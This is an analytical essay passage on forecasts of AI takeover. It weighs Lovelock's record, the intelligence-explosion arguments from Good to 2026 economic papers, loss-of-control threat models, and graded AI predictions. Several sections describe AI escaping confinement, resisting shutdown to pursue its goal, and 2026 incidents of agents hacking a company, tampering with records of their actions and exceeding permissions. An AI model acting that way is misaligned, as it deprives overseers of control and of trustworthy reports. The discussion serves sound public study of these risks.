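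Two years later he gave a better explanation in an interview with Nature, reprinted in Scientific American's *"Gaia Hypothesis" Originator James Lovelock Reflects on His Career* (2014). He called *The Revenge of Gaia* "over the top". Ancient ice from Greenland and Antarctica shows that temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together, and he had been tempted to draw a straight line through the data to predict the temperature in a given year. But he had forgotten that the oceans store about a thousand times as much heat as the air and the land surface, so the planet warms slowly.

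This explains well why he got the dates wrong, but it doesn't explain his prediction of billions of deaths, which also depended on what would happen to harvests, borders and governments. He was also unfair to call it "a mistake we all made", because Lenart had already pointed out that no climate model projected such a straight line. When Nature asked Lovelock about the next hundred years, he said the question was impossible to answer, but then predicted that things would be nowhere near as bad as the worst case.

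By the 2016 interview he had moved further towards dismissing the problem. He said that carbon dioxide was rising "nowhere near as fast" as scientists had expected, and that their computer models weren't reliable. Climate scientists who reviewed the interview for Science Feedback said this was wrong. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution noted that carbon dioxide had recently passed 400 parts per million, in line with projections. Zeke Hausfather found that it had risen slightly faster than projected. He suspected that Lovelock was confusing it with temperature, but temperatures were also within the projected range. Lovelock also said that one sizable volcano would throw all the models off. The reviewers replied that a large eruption cools the planet for only a few years and that models handle this well.

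Lovelock changed direction again. Griffin reports that in 2018 he was saying the Earth was in dire trouble and might soon suffer severe climate disasters. The next year he told Appleyard that people needed to replace fossil fuels "almost immediately".

### The ten-year rule

In the same interview in which he gave 2100 as his deadline for the robots, Lovelock said that anyone who predicts more than five to ten years ahead is "a bit of an idiot." By that rule, he should have predicted nothing beyond September 2026, and his deadline was more than eight times as far away.

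If the robot prediction was only talk, Lovelock wasn't being inconsistent, but then readers have no reason to treat the date as a forecast. Alternatively, his rule may have been wrong. Hausfather objected to it because climate scientists have a reasonably good record over longer periods. Lovelock's own best story is also a counterexample, since he claimed to have told Shell in 1965 what 2000 would be like. But his reason for the rule was that "so many things can change unexpectedly", and that is more true of machines than of the climate. The future of machines depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on what governments and companies choose to do with them, while carbon dioxide traps heat regardless of what people think. Lovelock had therefore given his readers a good reason to ignore the date, though this doesn't prove that the robots won't come.

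### Having ideas and filtering them

The share of correct forecasts in the table is not a reliable measure of Lovelock's accuracy. Journalists tend to quote the most startling things a person says, so his duller and perhaps better forecasts are probably missing. Some of the wording is also the journalists' rather than his. The climate forecasts come from a single belief about how fast the Earth would heat up, so they are closer to one big mistake than to several separate ones.

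Lovelock tended to go to extremes with great confidence. He said that CFCs posed no conceivable hazard, then that climate change would kill nearly everyone, and then that nothing much was happening to the climate. Hausfather noticed this in 2016 and quoted the late climatologist Stephen Schneider, who thought that "the end of the world" and "good for you" were the two least likely outcomes of climate change. Aitkenhead once asked Lovelock whether his predictions differed from other people's because of scientific understanding or personality, and he said it was personality.

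Caldeira sympathetically explained to Science Feedback that creative people get great ideas by having many ideas and throwing out the bad ones, and that many of them are better at having ideas than at throwing them out. This fits Lovelock, whose willingness to say what nobody else was saying produced both the test for life on Mars and the prediction about breeding pairs in the Arctic. If Caldeira is right, Lovelock's startling ideas were worth looking into, but other people had to check them before anyone relied on them.

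Lovelock deserves credit for admitting his mistakes in public, which many forecasters never do. He told Nature that this was easier for an independent scientist than for someone with an employer. But it also matters how far a forecaster changes his mind, and on what evidence. Someone who had given mass death by 2100 a 10% chance could have lowered it to 8% after a few mild years. Lovelock gave no probabilities, so he could only replace one confident prediction with another. He did much the same with machines. In 2015 he doubted that they could ever have true intelligence, and a year later he expected them to take over by 2100.

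## What arguments have other scientists and writers given?

Lovelock's record is a reason not to accept a forecast just because he made it. But other people, some long before him, reached similar conclusions and gave arguments that readers can check. The oldest argument is that machines will replace humans as one species replaces another. A later one is that machines will design better machines, which will design better ones still. AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton now most often raise the worry that people will build something very capable and then find they can't correct it.

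### Succession by evolution

Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he applied the theory to tools in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive forms of mechanical life, and the machinery of his own day as their descendants. He argued that machines were changing far faster than animals ever had. People were giving them the power to run and regulate themselves, which he thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

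Butler expected the machines that succeeded us to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because machines couldn't exist without them. He still ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. If this seemed impossible, he argued, that proved people's servitude had already begun.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper describing machines as extensions of the human body, which is nearly the opposite view. His fullest version of the argument is in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has banned machinery. According to Sci Phi Journal, the narrator may face trial for owning a watch, and he learns the reason for the ban from an old text called "The Book of the Machines". The text answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by comparing people to the bumblebees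 that pollinate red clover. The clover can't reproduce without the bees, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the argument in earnest in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals. In this theory, carbon compounds were at first useful additions to the crystals, then became able to copy themselves and carried on without the clay. Moravec thought machines were about to do the same to human bodies. Robots would start as tools, learn to run their own mines and factories, and eventually continue our civilisation without us. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and he thought of them as humanity's children rather than its conquerors. Nobody has confirmed that life began in clay, so the theory is only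 a hypothetical example of a helper replacing its host.

Both men face the objection Lovelock faced, that people choose which machines to copy and choose the useful ones. Moravec answered that competition limits what those choices can achieve. A country might prefer to keep people in charge of its factories and its army, but if full automation works better, rivals that adopt it will grow richer and stronger until the country copies them or loses to them, so every buyer can choose freely and still help bring about a result that none of them wanted.

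People also come to depend on useful machines, even when the machines have no aims of their own. A hospital that buys scheduling software can go back to paper in the first month. Ten years later, the staff who understood the paper system have retired, the hospital treats twice as many patients, and patients would die if it went back. Butler's imaginary author anticipated this when he wrote of the servant turning into the master by steps too small to notice.

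Still, people can need something without being ruled by it, as with sewers, which they need at least as much as computers. Growing dependence shows only that people might be unable to get rid of machines. Butler and Moravec predicted that machines would replace us as the dominant form of life. For that to happen, the machines that spread must at some point stop being the ones that serve people. The prediction depends mostly on this premise, and neither man gives much reason to believe it beyond competition.

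If the premise is true, Butler's comparison with horses is less comforting than he intended. Americans kept more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but only about three million by 1960, when tractors and cars did their work.

### Self-improvement

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. People would no longer need to work, and the outcome would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He made the argument more precise in an essay usually dated to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

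1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

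Such a machine could, by definition, design better ones. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left readers to infer that the process could repeat. The argument depends on the word "unquestionably", because a process can achieve less each time it repeats, as when the tenth pass over a whetstone sharpens a knife much less than the first.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that machines would surpass people in ability. Good left open what would happen next. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the essay by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to the journalist James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced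 by "extinction". Good had also thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century, but they did not.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the question of docility in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that a machine like Good's would be no more a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep it locked up. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you do, you could spend five years working out helpful advice that would also set you free, and less than three minutes would pass for them. This makes it plausible that people would lose control of such a machine, but only if the machine already exists and has some reason to leave. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that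 the human era would end shortly after it arrived.

#### Do improvements get harder?

A better designer may also face a harder problem. If a machine is twice as good at research as the one before, but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, that improvement will take 50% longer. Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that an intelligence explosion is likely, treated this as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much thinking ability people or machines would gain by using the ability they already have to get more.

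Two papers from September 2026 use data from AI research to address this question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers whether AI systems that did the research and development could make years of progress in months. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while a better chip takes years to manufacture.

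Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million. AI companies now employ a few thousand. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, though a million mediocre researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would.

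Whether these researchers would keep speeding up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Good's loop therefore speeds up when the ratio *r* = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is above 1, and slows down when it is below 1.

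Estimates from three branches of AI research put *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

But nobody knows *r* precisely. The 90% intervals for the three branches run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in the first two the data are compatible with progress that slows. If β exceeded λ by the same margin, the doublings would take 4.5 months, then 5.9, then 7.7. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from the added computing power instead. The researchers also used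 a crude measure of effort, the number of people publishing papers.

Research can also slow down because AI developers need computing power for experiments and have to wait for training runs to finish. A large run can take three months or more, and more capable researchers, whether people or programs, would still have to wait for it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much the waiting would matter.

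#### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's "unquestionably". Their models show that machines could do all the research without causing an explosion, either because ideas become harder to find or because the work is limited by something machines can't supply. They also roughly estimate whether progress is already speeding up further progress.

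They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, a research group. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency, which adds about 0.065 of a point to the index. For progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

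The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain works out to only 9% a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

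The 9% is an average over a period when the payoff was probably rising, so the newest models may be closer to the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't keeping up, each unit of effort produces less progress, and the threshold should be higher than 15%.

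Chan and colleagues also write that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The two groups also define an intelligence explosion differently. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress take months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Progress that became ten times faster and later levelled off could meet only the first definition. Ord uses the term even more loosely, including for cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

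AI progress could fizzle out if AI speeds up only part of the work of building better AI. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one job to almost nothing, training needs about half as much in total, and further cuts to that job will hardly help. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may also get much better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at judging which research is worth doing.

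The research group METR found some evidence of this in a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 separate improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each to improve an already heavily optimised version, and the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents with apple-picking robots to examine the complaint that agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

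On the other side, AI is doing much more of the research than it was. Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, show that the share of research its systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that this does not prove there is a sustained loop of improvement, because each round must also make the next one easier.

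Good was too sure, but diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion. AI researchers remain divided about it, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Loss of control

Machines could escape human control without improving themselves explosively. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a talk to a society in Manchester, Alan Turing said that once machines had started to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

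The "therefore" needs more support, because greater intelligence does not always bring control. Civil servants are often cleverer than the ministers they work for and still usually do as they are told. In a BBC talk the same year, Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way people might stay in charge.

#### Machines that people can't correct

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained how people might lose control of machines without facing a clever enemy. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that a draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. He was answering people who thought that a machine could never surprise its makers because it only did what they told it to.

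Wiener's main concern was a machine that acts too fast for people to step in and pursues a purpose they described badly. He argued that people who use such a machine had better be sure its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country needs, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

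Something similar happened on a small scale in 2012, when faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software wasn't intelligent, but it was fast, and its trades were hard to undo.

Wiener's argument is only about people losing control, and it holds only if they can't interfere with the machine. As long as they can stop it and try again, a badly described purpose is only a nuisance.

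In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired in 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about machines that could copy themselves. He argued that a bomb explodes only once, but one self-copying robot can become many. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and could replace us. Joy also quoted a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide", and was disturbed to learn that the terrorist Ted Kaczynski had written it. Butler had made the same argument about dependence, and such dependence would also make Turing's power switch useless. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

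John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, replied that Joy had left society out. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements all affect what happens to an invention, and they had recently slowed the spread of genetically modified food. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the outcome as settled, but it's less reassuring about a machine that copies itself faster than courts can act.

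#### Hinton's warnings

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. One of his reasons for concern is similar to Turing's remark about machines talking to each other, but more technical. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they have learned by exchanging the numbers that store it. People have to explain things in words, which is much slower. Hinton concluded that digital minds might soon become better than ours.

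That is an argument for machines surpassing people in ability. To argue that people could then lose control of them, Hinton adds that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. For example, an AI travel agent could book a better holiday of any kind if it had your passwords.

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. He gave no calculation for this. In 2025 he suggested that engineers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a baby is one of the few less intelligent beings that control a more intelligent one. *AI Godfather Hinton's First Paper on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Dong, 2026), an article in Chinese, reports that Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the intelligence explosion was an old idea, but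 that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

#### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go much further than Hinton. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people, the AI will kill everyone.

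They start from the way companies make AI. Engineers adjust a modern model's billions of numbers until it does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't read its aims from the result. Doing well in training also doesn't guarantee that the model has the aims its trainers intended. Evolution similarly favoured humans who had children, but humans now use contraception, and they satisfy their taste for sweet food with sweeteners they invented that have no calories.

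Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligent AI to have strange aims that nobody chose. Almost any aim would give it reason to acquire energy and materials, and to prevent people from switching it off or building a rival, even if it didn't hate them. They also think engineers would get only one real try, because a method that works on weak systems has to work the first time on a system strong enough to escape, much as engineers can't call back a space probe to repair it after launch.

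The book gives no date for any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. This is reasonable in principle, but we can predict that the ice will melt because people have watched it happen many times, and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence.

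Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, objected that it doesn't properly defend the idea of a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn from failures that are serious but survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the first system able to defeat humanity would still be new in the one respect that matters. The faster I. J. Good's loop runs, the less practice people will get. Anthropic is trying to automate its own research, yet its *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

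Some survivable failures have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that agents from a group of roughly 1,200 also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute also reported agents exceeding their permissions that summer. These incidents show that AI agents can cooperate in breaking rules without anyone intending it, but they don't show that the agents wanted power or could have kept it once people started looking for them.

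#### The critics

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the idea that intelligent machines would naturally want control. In "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals who competed for status and mates. They argued that machines didn't evolve that way, so they will have the drive only if someone builds it in.

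This is a good answer to anyone who imagines machines as ambitious people, but a weaker one to Hinton, whose argument doesn't require machines to have such a drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in an online debate with LeCun that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun replied that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would not give it that goal without safeguards, and that people could correct the goal if it caused trouble.

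The disagreement is about Wiener's conditions. LeCun expects engineers to state the purpose well enough and to have time to fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can't do either with current methods. The Hugging Face break-in counts somewhat against LeCun, because skilled engineers failed to keep their agents within bounds. But people discovered what had happened and responded, as he would expect.

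LeCun also doubts that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, can lead to human-level intelligence, as does the psychologist Gary Marcus. If they are right, the danger is further off, but it doesn't go away, since someone may find a method that works. In "AI risk ≠ AGI risk" (2023), Marcus argued that unreliable programs can do great harm if people give them enough power, however far they are from superintelligence. He considers human extinction unlikely, partly because people are resourceful and live all over the world. Those advantages would help against a pandemic or a crashed power grid, but less against machines capable enough to plan for them.

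### Images from fiction

Many people's idea of a machine takeover comes from stories, and Čapek's *R.U.R.* supplied much of the imagery. In the play, an island factory makes robots out of something like flesh, not metal, and sells them as labourers and soldiers. The robots rise up and kill everyone except one builder who works with his hands. They spare him because someone has burned the formula for making more robots, and they beg him to rediscover it. Like Butler's machines, they still depend on people. The play isn't evidence that machines will revolt, because Čapek decided what happened. It can also mislead, because someone looking for hatred and marching armies could overlook a machine like Wiener's, which does exactly what people asked for.

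### The arguments compared

| Author | Year | Mechanism | Sense of takeover | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863, 1872 | Machines evolve with human help while people grow dependent on them | Replace humans as the dominant form of life | None |
| Turing | 1951 | Thinking machines learn from each other and never die | Escape control | None: "at some stage" |
| Wiener | 1960 | A fast machine pursues a badly stated purpose | Escape control | None |
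| Good | 1965 | Machines design better machines | Surpass people in ability | More likely than not before 2001 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots take over human culture and reproduce without us | Replace humans as the dominant form of life | Robots with human intelligence common by about 2038 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Good's loop, with machines too clever to confine | Surpass people, then escape control | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
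| Joy | 2000 | Self-copying machines spread, and people can't do without them | Escape control, then replace humans | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 |
| Hinton | 2023–2026 | Digital minds share knowledge and seek control as a means to other goals | Surpass people, then escape control | 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years (given in 2024) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Training produces strange aims in a system that people can't stop | Escape control, then kill everyone | No date; near certain if anyone builds it with current methods |
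| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates | Surpass people, with a risk of escaping control | None for the explosion; months-long research projects perhaps automated by mid-2028 |

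## How have dated predictions about thinking machines turned out?

Several people who expected machines to overtake humans gave a date, and many of those dates have passed. The most famous example comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a speech Simon gave in November 1957, they predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. One chess expert, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembered laughing because he "knew too much about chess". He was right to doubt the ten-year deadline, since the best programs were still well below master level in 1968, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, and no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

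Alan Turing set a longer timeline, predicting that in about fifty years computers would be hard to tell from people in a short typed conversation (Turing, 1950). The table compares these predictions with others from the same period.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes, an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of telling computer from person | About 2000 | Clearly met by 2025 | Up to 25 years too early |
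| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 | About 30 years too early, or more on a strict reading |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet | At least 40 years too early |
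| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Not yet | At least 25 years too early |
| Minsky, as quoted in 1970: a machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–1978 | Not by then, and people still argue about whether it has happened | More than 40 years too early |

The theorem prediction is hard to score because people had posed the Robbins conjecture in the 1930s, so the program proved it but didn't discover it. AI systems have since settled other open problems, but only after Simon and Newell's 1967 deadline. In *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020), the economist Timothy Taylor quotes a broader prediction from the same speech, that in a "visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

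I. J. Good's miss is the most forgivable because he said only that the machine he predicted was more likely than not. If he meant 60%, he should have expected such predictions to fail two times in five. Simon said flatly in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Sixty-one years later they can't, so his estimate was too short by at least a factor of three.

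The last row may be unfair to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. The journalist Brad Darrach attributed the words to him in Life magazine, and Minsky said Darrach had misquoted him. But Minsky had written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", a prediction that was also too early on most readings.

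### The imitation game

Turing's forecast is the most exact in the table. In his game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that the 70% figure is part of his forecast for about 2000 and not part of the test itself, though people often treat it as the pass mark. Turing thought the full test was much harder. In 1952 he said on BBC radio that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

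Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 284 students and paid online participants. Interrogators talked to a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers told some of the language models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. They analysed 1,023 games.

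| Program | Interrogators took the program for the person | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did. Even without it, GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast overall, though the students identified it correctly 72% of the time, slightly more often than he predicted. ELIZA missed his 70% threshold by only seven points, so his forecast was much less demanding than people usually suppose. Interrogators in 2000 had less experience of chatbots and might have been easier to fool, but nobody knows how close a good program of that year would have come to meeting it.

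How wrong Turing was therefore depends on what counts. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 10 of 30 judges in London, just enough to meet the forecast. Proudfoot fairly objects that the chatbot did not pass the Turing test, but Turing hadn't forecast a pass by 2000. Thirty judges are too few to prove much, though. The first very large trial was an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. *Who are you?* reports that players facing a bot recognised it only 60% of the time.

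Interrogators also gave the machines an easy test. Jones and Bergen found that 61% of games included small talk, but interrogators were right most often when they said something bizarre or typed commands meant to confuse a language model. A few trained interrogators with an hour each would be much harder to fool.

Turing predicted the hardware accurately but underestimated the difficulty of the task. He assumed a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is roughly the memory of a home computer in 2000. The LLaMa model in the experiment consists of 405 billion numbers, which at 16 binary digits each would take up more than 6,000 times as much space as Turing assumed.

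### Grading Ray Kurzweil

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to grade him. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised volunteers to check the predictions for both years.

Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 claims and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. He reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that nine people graded for him directly, while a second group graded separately through a volunteering website. For 2019, 34 people graded 105 claims. The 2019 shares below come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

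| | 2009, nine graders | 2009, second group | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | About 12% | About 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and marked 102 of 108 as right (94%) or, in another count, 127 of 147 (86%). Both rates are at least twice what either group gave him. Some of the gap comes from vagueness, since whether a prediction counts as true can depend on how strictly the reader takes a word like "common". Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

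These percentages are less informative than they look. One grader pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and also that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The grader marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the more interesting prediction had failed. Many of the claims also depend on one another, so if Kurzweil was wrong about headsets, he would also be wrong about what people would do with them. His graders agreed completely on five of the claims for 2019, and all five were false and concerned virtual reality or lifelike three-dimensional calls.

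Luck also affects how predictions turn out. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both claims were false in 2019 and arguably true in 2020, because of a pandemic that had nothing to do with his reasoning. But he did well on some things that weren't obvious in 1999, such as widespread strong encryption alongside constant worry about privacy. Most people writing in 1999 would probably have done worse, but nobody has graded a comparable set of predictions by someone else.

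### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Famous predictions can't show how people usually predict AI, so *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the author gave a range and the year the probability reached 50% if the author gave probabilities. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier post about the collection, calls it "necessarily incomplete".

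Predictions often differed by fifty years. The most popular horizon was 16 to 25 years, which covered 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. That is only about a third of the predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster only weak evidence that experts favour this range. It therefore gives only weak support to the cynical view that forecasters choose twenty years because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that they will have retired before anyone checks.

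They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the author's expected death, so they rejected the theory. The test doesn't rule out a weaker form of wishful thinking. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to be alive to enjoy it, but that prediction wouldn't count towards the 22%.

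Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, rested on a mistake. While working with their data at AI Impacts, Grace (2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*) discovered that the spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how the person had reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. An AI researcher who built a model therefore went into the non-expert group, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and two others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

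Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic. That could be because they know the most about it, or because people who think a goal is near are more likely to spend their careers on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or which group was more accurate.

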